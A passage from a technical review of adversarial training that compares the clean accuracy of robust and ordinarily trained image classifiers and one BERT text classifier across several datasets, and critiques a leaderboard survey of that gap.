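They also warned that the benefit depends on the model being able to reach large margins. If a model already fits its training data poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

### A loss on CIFAR-10

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained two residual networks on CIFAR-10 against seven steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255. Compared with standard training, clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 79.4% for the smaller network and from 95.2% to 87.3% for one with layers ten times as wide. The wide network's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 3.5% to 45.8%.

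The attack was stronger than in 2014, and the images were harder to classify. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD at a radius of 0.3, almost ten times 8/255, and clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%. In the CTBENCH comparison described earlier, PGD training at this radius lowered clean accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So neither a strong attack nor a large radius lowers clean accuracy much when the images are simple digits.

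Training with a weaker attack would probably not have prevented the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large single-step perturbations learned to resist only that attack. These networks did poorly on unperturbed images and had no robustness to PGD. CIFAR-10's harder images are therefore the most likely cause of the loss, although the dataset differs from MNIST in too many ways for this comparison to identify which difference matters.

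### The radius

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) varied the training radius with the same network and training schedule. Each entry below gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under 20-step PGD at the training radius.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary, clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 93.1 / 86.8 | 91.1 / 79.3 | 88.5 / 65.5 | 84.1 / 43.1 |
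| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 95.4% | 94.7 / 88.6 | 93.2 / 81.9 | 90.9 / 68.7 | 86.4 / 45.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.4% | 69.8 / 57.9 | 66.1 / 48.8 | 61.1 / 34.3 | 55.6 / 20.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 78.4% | 74.5 / 61.3 | 71.4 / 51.7 | 67.2 / 39.4 | 60.2 / 23.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 60.4% | 60.2 / 53.0 | 58.2 / 48.2 | 55.4 / 42.6 | 51.5 / 36.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 69.8% | 69.1 / 59.8 | 67.5 / 54.4 | 64.4 / 47.6 | 59.8 / 39.6 |

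In every row, clean accuracy falls as the radius grows. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each of the first two radius levels lowers it by about two points, and each of the last four lowers it by about 1.1 points. At the smallest radius, the drop can be small. The larger network, WRN-28-10, lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while its accuracy under attacks of 1/255 rose from 50.4% to 88.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 lost only 0.2 points, which is within the sampling error for 10,000 test images.

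Adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 reduces clean accuracy about twice as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and at smaller radii more than twice as much. CIFAR-100 has more classes and fewer training images per class, so the difference could come from finer distinctions between classes or from a shortage of examples.

The Tiny ImageNet results need some caution. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 design at a radius of 8/255 and measured 46.3% clean accuracy and 21.8% under ten steps of PGD, compared with Hou and Liu's 51.5% and 36.8%. Training details alone can't easily explain the 15-point gap under attack. The two groups may have prepared the images or scaled the perturbations differently, in which case their radii are not equivalent.

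Developers can recover some clean accuracy by training with a smaller radius or, with a method such as TRADES, by reducing the weight on robustness. In Hou and Liu's experiments, the smaller radius preserved more robustness at similar clean accuracy. Adversarial training at a radius of 2/255 gave 91.1% clean accuracy and 28.7% accuracy under attacks of 8/255. TRADES with a low weight on robustness gave 91.5% clean accuracy but only 3.3% under the same attacks.

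### Network size

If adversarially trained networks lose clean accuracy because they are too small to be both accurate and robust, larger ones should lose less. Mądry and colleagues found an extreme case that fits this prediction. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned about this kind of underfitting.

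For networks of more usual size, the results are mixed. Widening the CIFAR-10 network tenfold reduced the clean loss from 13.3 points to 7.9. In the experiments of Hou and Liu at 8/255, replacing ResNet-18 with WRN-28-10 had a smaller effect:

| Dataset | Gain in clean accuracy, ordinary training | Gain in clean accuracy, adversarial training | Loss with ResNet-18 | Loss with WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
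| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 19.8 | 18.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.4 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 10.0 |

An ordinary network already classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and has little room to improve, so almost any improvement in the adversarially trained network narrows the gap in clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, where both networks had plenty of room to improve, the larger design helped ordinary training slightly more and the gap widened. Larger networks clearly improve the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models, but these results only weakly support the idea that a lack of capacity causes the gap.

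### More training images

Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using both standard training and adversarial training with ℓ∞ perturbations of several sizes. The gap in clean accuracy between the two shrank as the number of training images grew, and they extrapolated that more data should eliminate it.

The trend supports the theory that robust training needs more examples, but it is less certain that enough examples would close the gap in clean accuracy. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues still lost 7.9 points when trained on all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's training images, and the gap could level off above zero even with more images.

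On MNIST, adversarial training lowered clean error most when there were few training digits. The advantage disappeared as the standard and adversarially trained networks approached the same small error. This fits the staircase theory, in which robust training helps when the robust rule is also simple.

The extra images may not need labels. In a simulation of the staircase, robust self-training with 1,000 unlabelled points brought the clean error close to that of ordinary training. Carmon and colleagues (2019) tested the method on CIFAR-10 in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that paper, the method achieved higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training on the labelled images alone.

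Extra images do not always improve both clean and robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues added unlabelled images, peak robust accuracy rose, but final clean accuracy was lower than with most of their other remedies. The clean figure is weak evidence because their results fluctuated so much between epochs. Generated images helped more consistently in certified training, raising both the clean and the certified accuracy of the Lipschitz networks described earlier.

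Adding training images may also raise the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network, so higher clean accuracy in the adversarially trained network alone doesn't show that the gap has closed. A fair comparison requires training both networks on the added images.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, varied the number of training images to separate accuracy from robustness. They objected that earlier evidence for a conflict came from comparing different architectures and training methods, so they fixed both and trained five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. The datasets included handwritten characters, Fashion-MNIST and photographs of faces, and the attack had a radius of 0.3. More images improved clean accuracy without making the networks less robust.

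Stutz and colleagues measured robustness by the share of correctly classified images on which an attack succeeded. If an attack succeeds on half of these images, a network with 90% clean accuracy has 45% robust accuracy, and one with 98% has 49%. So if more data raises clean accuracy and leaves the success rate unchanged, robust accuracy rises too. This shows that a developer can improve accuracy without giving up robustness, but testing whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy requires comparing it with ordinary training on the same number of images.

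Stutz and colleagues also found that the effect on clean accuracy depends on the kind of perturbation. Usual attacks add noise-like patterns that move a picture away from the set of realistic images, almost at a right angle to it. Stutz and colleagues built an alternative attack with an image generator, which represents each picture as a short list of numbers and can turn the list back into a picture. Changing the list slightly produced realistic changes, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail. Training on these pictures improved clean accuracy. This attack finds pictures that could plausibly appear in a test set, so the training works much like adding well-chosen examples. It is unlikely to protect against ordinary pixel attacks, which leave the set of realistic images.

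### Unequal tuning

Even when the network and dataset are the same, a training setting unrelated to robustness can change whether adversarial training slightly raises or slightly lowers the error. Raghunathan and colleagues obtained a lower error with adversarial training on MNIST, while Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a different choice of starting parameters, which made their training problem easier to optimise.

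On CIFAR-10, the choice of robust training method alone changes clean accuracy by several points. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results with a ResNet-18 at 8/255, averaged over three runs. MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies, and Cons-AT trains the network to make consistent predictions on attacked versions of the same image. RAAT, described earlier, is Wang and colleagues' own method and uses smaller perturbations near the decision boundary.

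| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| MART | 77.9% | 46.7% |
| Cons-AT | 83.4% | 47.7% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% |

Clean accuracy varies by almost six points and accuracy under AutoAttack by little more than one. A developer who chose MART would therefore overestimate the clean accuracy that this level of robustness requires. Even the highest clean accuracy in the table is about 11 points below the 95.1% that Hou and Liu measured for an ordinary ResNet-18, so better methods have recovered only a small part of the loss on this network. (The ordinary network comes from another group's experiment, which makes the difference approximate.)

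The choice of checkpoint has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues kept the checkpoint that was most robust to PGD, and it was 51.8% accurate under ten steps of the attack. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 was only 43.1% accurate under 20 steps, but its clean accuracy was 1.2 points higher. The extra steps can explain only part of the difference in accuracy under attack. Robust overfitting may explain much of the rest, since Rice and colleagues' networks also tended to become slightly more accurate on clean images as they lost robustness.

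A learning rate or penalty that suits ordinary training may not suit adversarial training, so using identical settings for both does not solve the problem. For example, dropout narrowed the gap in clean accuracy in Yang and colleagues' SVHN experiments.

### Networks that take the radius as an input

Hou and Liu suggest that one network can handle several attack radii if it receives the expected radius along with the image. Their Threat Conditional Network uses the radius to rescale and shift the outputs of its internal layers, which adds only 4.6% more parameters. During training, they draw the attack radius at random, choosing zero more often than the others, and give the network that radius.

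Hou and Liu report 93.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a network configured for no attack, and 45.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 with one configured for an attack of that size. Because the settings differ, the two figures together do not show that robustness has little effect on clean accuracy. The table separates the two settings and adds the alternatives that Hou and Liu tested. All the single networks are versions of ResNet-18.

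| Network | Clean | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training at random radii | 87.6% | 39.2% |
| Ensemble with five times the parameters | 94.5% | 20.1% |
| Conditional network, told 0 | 93.9% | 11.7% |
| Conditional network, told 8/255 | 87.4% | 45.2% |

A developer who cannot detect attacks has to choose one setting in advance. With the setting at zero, the network is nearly as accurate as an ordinary one on clean images but misclassifies most attacked images. With the setting at 8/255, it is more accurate than a network trained with standard adversarial training, by 3.4 points on clean images and 2.1 points under attack. This improvement requires no knowledge of the attack, but a 7.7-point loss in clean accuracy remains. Hou and Liu leave the problem of an unknown radius to future work.

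Giving the network the radius accounts for part of the improvement. Adversarial training at random radii without this information reached the same clean accuracy but was six points less accurate under attack. The ensemble, which combines several networks, kept clean accuracy high but was less robust.

The method was less successful on Tiny ImageNet. The conditional ResNet-18 reached 55.0% clean accuracy when set for no attack, compared with 60.4% for ordinary training. When set for an attack radius of 8/255, it reached 34.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 36.8% for a network trained only at that radius.

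### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

Developers now often take a network pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own data. Such a network might lose less clean accuracy when it becomes robust, because it has already learned good features. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) tested this in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, using the vision transformers ViT-B, ViT-S and Swin-B, pretrained on ImageNet, and a radius of 8/255. Before adversarial fine-tuning, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0% in every case.

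| Network | Dataset | Clean before | Clean after | AutoAttack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.0% | 41.2% |
| ViT-S | CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 83.1% | 40.5% |
| Swin-B | CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 72.0% | 35.9% |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 64.1% | 22.6% |
| ViT-B | Tiny ImageNet | 80.9% | 58.8% | 14.9% |

After adversarial fine-tuning, the pretrained ViT-B still lost 11.2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 22 on each of the other datasets, at least as much as the networks that Hou and Liu trained at the same radius. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was nevertheless higher than that of Hou and Liu's WRN-28-10, so pretraining improves clean accuracy after adversarial training even though it doesn't reduce the loss.

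Adversarial training may lower clean accuracy by overwriting useful features from pretraining. If so, freezing most of the parameters should protect clean accuracy. The sparse method of Wang and colleagues fine-tunes only the parameters whose gradients are largest under attack, 3.6% of the total in ViT-B. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network was about as robust as the fully fine-tuned one, with 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 82.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the frozen parameters left the network less able to fit clean images, and acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the trade-off.

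Fully fine-tuned ViT-B was 11.2 percentage points less accurate than the original network on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 test images, but only 7.4 points less accurate on strongly corrupted versions. The gap narrowed because corruption reduced the original network's accuracy more, though it reduced the accuracy of both.

Part of the loss in clean accuracy in such experiments can come from the fine-tuning itself. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) controlled for this in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*. Their networks estimate where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar picture in a database of known places, instead of assigning a label, and accuracy is how often the best match is right. Besides training with attacks of up to 4/255, they fine-tuned a copy of one network, SuperVLAD, with the same data and schedule but no attacks.

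On Nordland, a set of pictures taken along a railway line in different seasons, the robust network was 17.0 points less accurate on clean pictures than the original. The control network lost 6.5 points, so more than a third of the robust network's loss came from fine-tuning on other data rather than from robustness. On SPED, another test set with large changes in appearance, the robust network lost 21.1 points and the control lost less than two.

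Kira and colleagues also tried to limit the loss with an anchor, a penalty that keeps the network's internal description of an attacked picture close to the original network's description of the clean one. They adapted the idea from FARE, a method for fine-tuning the image encoder of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. The averages for SuperVLAD over four test sets are:

| Training | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
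|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 61.7% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| With the anchor | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |

Against attacks of size 2/255, the anchored network was as robust as the plain one and ten points more accurate on clean pictures, so plain fine-tuning lost more clean accuracy than this level of robustness required. Against attacks of size 4/255, the plain network was nine points better. The anchor may therefore act partly like a smaller training radius, which also favours accuracy on clean pictures and under weak attacks. A comparison with plain fine-tuning at a training radius of 2/255 would show how much the anchor adds beyond this effect.

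Kira and colleagues also tuned the two methods unequally. They searched over learning rates for both, but chose the anchor's weight, the training attack and the number of trainable layers with the anchored method in mind. They allowed a loss of at most five points of clean accuracy on validation pictures from two cities, and the anchored network stayed within that limit there. On SPED and Nordland, its losses were three to five times the limit. A developer who measures the loss of clean accuracy on one kind of picture may therefore badly underestimate it on another.

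### A text classifier

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy very little in an experiment with text. Hou and Liu trained a classifier based on BERT, a language model, to sort news articles from the AG News dataset by topic. The attack, TextFooler, replaces words with similar ones. Here ε limits how different a replacement may be, so it is not comparable with a radius for pixels.

| Training | Clean | Attack at ε = 0.3 | Attack at ε = 0.5 | Attack at ε = 0.9 |
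|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 40.0% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.3 | 94.5% | 45.9% | 19.4% | 8.2% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 94.3% | 47.9% | 29.6% | 14.7% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.9 | 93.1% | 50.2% | 33.9% | 23.3% |

Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the ordinary classifier's for ε up to 0.5, and was 1.1 points lower at ε = 0.9. However, the training improved robustness much less than it does on images. Even the most robust classifier misclassified over three quarters of the articles under the strongest attack, so the small loss of clean accuracy may partly reflect how little robustness the training added.

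## A survey of the accuracy gap in published robust models

The comparisons in the previous section each covered a handful of networks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, covered 186 models from four rankings on the RobustBench leaderboard. The leaderboard orders models by their accuracy under attack and also records their clean accuracy, but each ranking includes at most one ordinarily trained network. A reader who sees that a robust model has 84% clean accuracy therefore can't tell whether robust training cost 2 points or 10. Bunzel looked up published accuracies of ordinary models and calculated, for each robust model,

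$$\text{gap} \;=\; \text{clean accuracy of the robust model} \;-\; \text{clean accuracy of an ordinary model}.$$

A negative gap means that the robust model is less accurate on unperturbed images.

### Which ordinary model to compare with

The main reference values are:

- Best: the highest accuracy listed for the dataset on Papers with Code, a website that collects published results.
- Best by year: the highest accuracy listed up to the year in which the robust model appeared.
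- Median: the middle accuracy on the same list.
- Same architecture: the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design, or with a similar design if nobody has published a figure for the same one.

The table shows the mean gap in percentage points. The last column leaves out the models that Bunzel could match only to a similar design.

| Dataset and ball | Models | Best | Best by year | Median | Same architecture | Exact matches only |
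|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −11.92 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.70 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −29.40 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −17.76 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model matters to a developer who could use any available model. But it is a poor measure of how much robust training reduces clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have newer designs and often far more training data. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, about a third of the gap disappears when the architectures match. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model reaches 91.0% and the median one 82.6%, so the gap is 8.4 points larger when measured against the best model.

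Matching by year changes almost nothing, since the best CIFAR results date from 2020 or earlier and the best ImageNet result from 2022. The figures for the early years are also unreliable. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy listed for 2018 is 93.57%, but Bunzel's architecture table lists a 2016 network at 96.00%. The Papers with Code lists are incomplete, with only 20 to 22 ordinary models for each CIFAR dataset, so a single missing entry can matter.

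### The top CIFAR-10 model

Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 entry in the ℓ∞ norm has 93.60% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. It uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after adversarial training. The network is a WideResNet-94-16, which has a depth of 94 and a width multiplier of 16. Nobody seems to have published the accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-94-16, so the table below also includes three networks from the same family.

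| Ordinary model | Clean accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall, and best up to 2024 | 99.50% | −5.90 |
| Median | 98.90% | −5.30 |
| WideResNet-28-10, as reported by its designers | 96.00% | −2.40 |
| WideResNet-40-8 | 95.34% | −1.74 |
| WideResNet-28-10, as listed on RobustBench | 94.78% | −1.18 |

The largest gap in the table is five times the smallest. The last three rows probably understate how much robust training lowers clean accuracy, because their ordinary networks are much smaller than the robust one. Two reports on the same design, WideResNet-28-10, differ by 1.2 points, which is as much as the smallest gap.

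The robust accuracy of this model is also in doubt. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list it second in *RobustBench*, at 73.10%. They accept results from attacks stronger than AutoAttack and try to record the best known figure, which probably explains why theirs is lower than Bunzel's. Their robust accuracies for the top MeanSparse models on the other three tracks are also lower than Bunzel's, by 2.5 to 3.2 points. Both sources give the same clean accuracies, so the gaps in clean accuracy don't change.

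### Two models that appear to beat their references

Bunzel reports only two cases in which a robust model is more accurate than an ordinary network with the same architecture, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. Neither case shows that robust training can be done without reducing clean accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 case matches a WideResNet-70-16 that was trained with extra data and has 95.74% clean accuracy. Bunzel found no clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained WideResNet-70-16 and instead used the figure for a WideResNet-40-8, which has roughly a seventh as many parameters. Two other robust WideResNet-70-16 models on the same track also beat the WideResNet-40-8 figure, by 0.20 and 0.17 points, so the count of two is also wrong.

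The ImageNet case appears to be an ordinary ResNet-50 that Croce and colleagues include in their ImageNet ranking for comparison, with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The 30 ImageNet models have the average clean accuracy Bunzel gives, 73.12%, only if this network is one of them. Without it, the mean gap for the same architecture grows from 8.52 to 8.83 points.

### Errors in the architecture matches

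Of the 184 models with an architecture match, 94 have only an approximate one. On CIFAR-10, these approximations make the gap look slightly too small if they usually replace a large network with a smaller, less accurate one. The exact matches have slightly larger gaps, which is consistent with this, but they are a different set of models, so the difference could have another cause.

On CIFAR-100, the approximations distort the result much more, and in the other direction. Bunzel places the top entry, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its reference. The reference must be 95.34%, the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network of this kind is very unlikely to reach that accuracy on CIFAR-100, where WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75%. The largest gap on the track, 34.48 points for an entry with 60.86% clean accuracy, also fits this reference.

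All nine entries that contain a WideResNet-70-16 seem to have the wrong reference accuracy. Replacing it with 80.75% shrinks the mean gap on CIFAR-100 from the published 17.47 points to about 14.0, almost exactly the gap for exact matches. The published gap is therefore probably about 3.5 points too large.

The ordinary accuracies come from different papers and software projects, so even exactly matched models may have been trained differently. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel uses 93.02%, but Hou and Liu measured 95.1%, which would widen the gap of every ResNet-18 model by about two points. For WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses 96.00%, and Hou and Liu's lower figure of 95.4% would narrow the gap. On ImageNet, Bunzel chose the original published versions of the ordinary networks over newer versions trained with an improved recipe. Using the newer versions would presumably widen the gap.

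### Extra and generated images

Many robust models were trained on images that their ordinary counterparts never saw. According to Bunzel, 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ norm and 23.7% of the CIFAR-100 models used additional data. The real shares are probably higher, because the leaderboard does not count generated images as extra data. Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an older copy of the leaderboard table in which models trained on 50 million synthetic images are marked as using no extra data.

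This makes the cost of robust training look too small when the architectures match. The size of the effect is visible in one design. Hou and Liu's WideResNet-28-10 lost 9.0 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without extra images. The networks of the same design listed by Croce and colleagues did better:

| WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Robust | Gap to 96.00% |
|---|---|---|---|
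| Carmon and colleagues (2019), with unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% | −6.31 |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), with generated images | 92.44% | 67.31% | −3.56 |

Between 2019 and 2023, clean and robust accuracy rose together in a network of fixed size. Better training methods may account for part of this, since the images were not the only thing that changed.

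In the ℓ2 norm, the 2023 method brought the same design to 95.16% clean and 83.68% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 0.84 points below the ordinary network's 96.00%, the smallest gap among exact matches on that track, and slightly above the 94.78% of the ordinary network listed on the leaderboard. With enough images, adversarial training at this radius can come very close to the accuracy of ordinary training on the original 50,000 images. The comparison is not fair, however, because the ordinary network was not trained on the generated images.

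Unequal data has the opposite effect on the gap to the best model. Unlike most robust models, some of the best ordinary models were trained on huge outside collections of images. Bunzel tried to correct for this by repeating the calculation with only the ordinary models marked as using no additional data, but the best accuracy stayed the same on all four tracks. The marks are not a reliable filter, since the best remaining model on ImageNet is CoCa, which was trained on images paired with text.

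Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment with generated images, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's training set. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, the highest robust accuracy on the list of Croce and colleagues. They predicted from smaller training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data and computation.

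People might not do better. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues tested participants on attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked test pictures no longer fit their original label. The usual radius of 8/255 may therefore be too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures. If so, robust training trains networks to give the wrong answer for some perturbed images, and the theory of Min and others mentioned earlier implies that part of the clean accuracy gap could remain however much data is available. The study measured human accuracy only under attack, so it does not show how large that part would be.

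### Which models the averages include

A leaderboard average depends on which models researchers submitted. RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, which gives researchers little reason to preserve clean accuracy and probably widens the gap. A developer who cares more about clean accuracy could pick a lower-ranked model. For example, one WideResNet-28-10 entry from 2023 has 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 1.3 points higher and its robust accuracy 3.4 points lower than those of the 2023 WideResNet-28-10 in the table above. Classifiers that mix a robust network with an ordinary one exceed 95% clean accuracy.

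Some entries are barely robust. A 2020 copy of the leaderboard includes a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy but only 1.35% under attack. It fits the smallest exact-match gap that Bunzel found on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, 2.18 points. Such models make the average gap too small, because they gave up little clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness in return. In contrast, a single model with 44.73% clean accuracy widens the mean gap to the best CIFAR-10 model by 0.4 points. Bunzel has no architecture match for that model, so it does not affect the architecture column.

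The leaderboard also provides little evidence about certified training, because Croce and colleagues focus on robustness under attack and exclude models that use randomness, which rules out randomized smoothing. The survey's average accuracy loss of 8 points on CIFAR-10 does not apply to certified training, where the best method in CTBENCH lost 37 points at the same radius.

Older models raise the average gaps considerably. Among the ten most robust models on each track, the mean gap to the best ordinary model is 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, 13.06 on ImageNet and 21.21 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure is about half the average for that whole track. The yearly averages have improved too. On ImageNet, the average gap to the best model of the year fell from about 30 points in 2020 to 13.7 in 2024. Part of this improvement comes from new architectures, because the 2020 entries were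 all ResNets and many later ones are transformers.

Croce and colleagues list no model from after 2024, and Bunzel found none either. If later methods lose less clean accuracy, the survey overstates the current gap between robust and ordinary models. Better ordinary models could offset this by widening the gap, but only by up to half a point on CIFAR-10, where the best one is already that close to 100% accuracy.

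Several figure captions in Bunzel's paper contradict its tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.49%. Another gives the median of the ten best ordinary ImageNet models as 93.58%, while the tables give 89.85%. Using the higher value would widen the ImageNet accuracy gap by 3.7 points. The tables are more credible because their average clean accuracies for CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (ℓ2 norm) match the individual models that Croce and colleagues list.

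### Accuracy in use

None of these sources reports how much accuracy a deployed classifier lost through robust training. Bunzel argues that the gap matters to businesses, because a 2-point loss may be acceptable in exchange for protection while a 10-point loss may make a model unusable, but offers no data from a business. *TabularBench* is somewhat closer to practical applications, with more than 200 robust models for tabular data from areas such as finance and healthcare, but it is also a benchmark rather than a record of deployed systems.

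The accuracy loss can also be much larger on other kinds of images, as Kira and colleagues found. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An ordinary network still classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. On clean images, the same three networks were 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. Fog is an unfavourable case, because adversarial training improves average accuracy across the same collection of corruptions.
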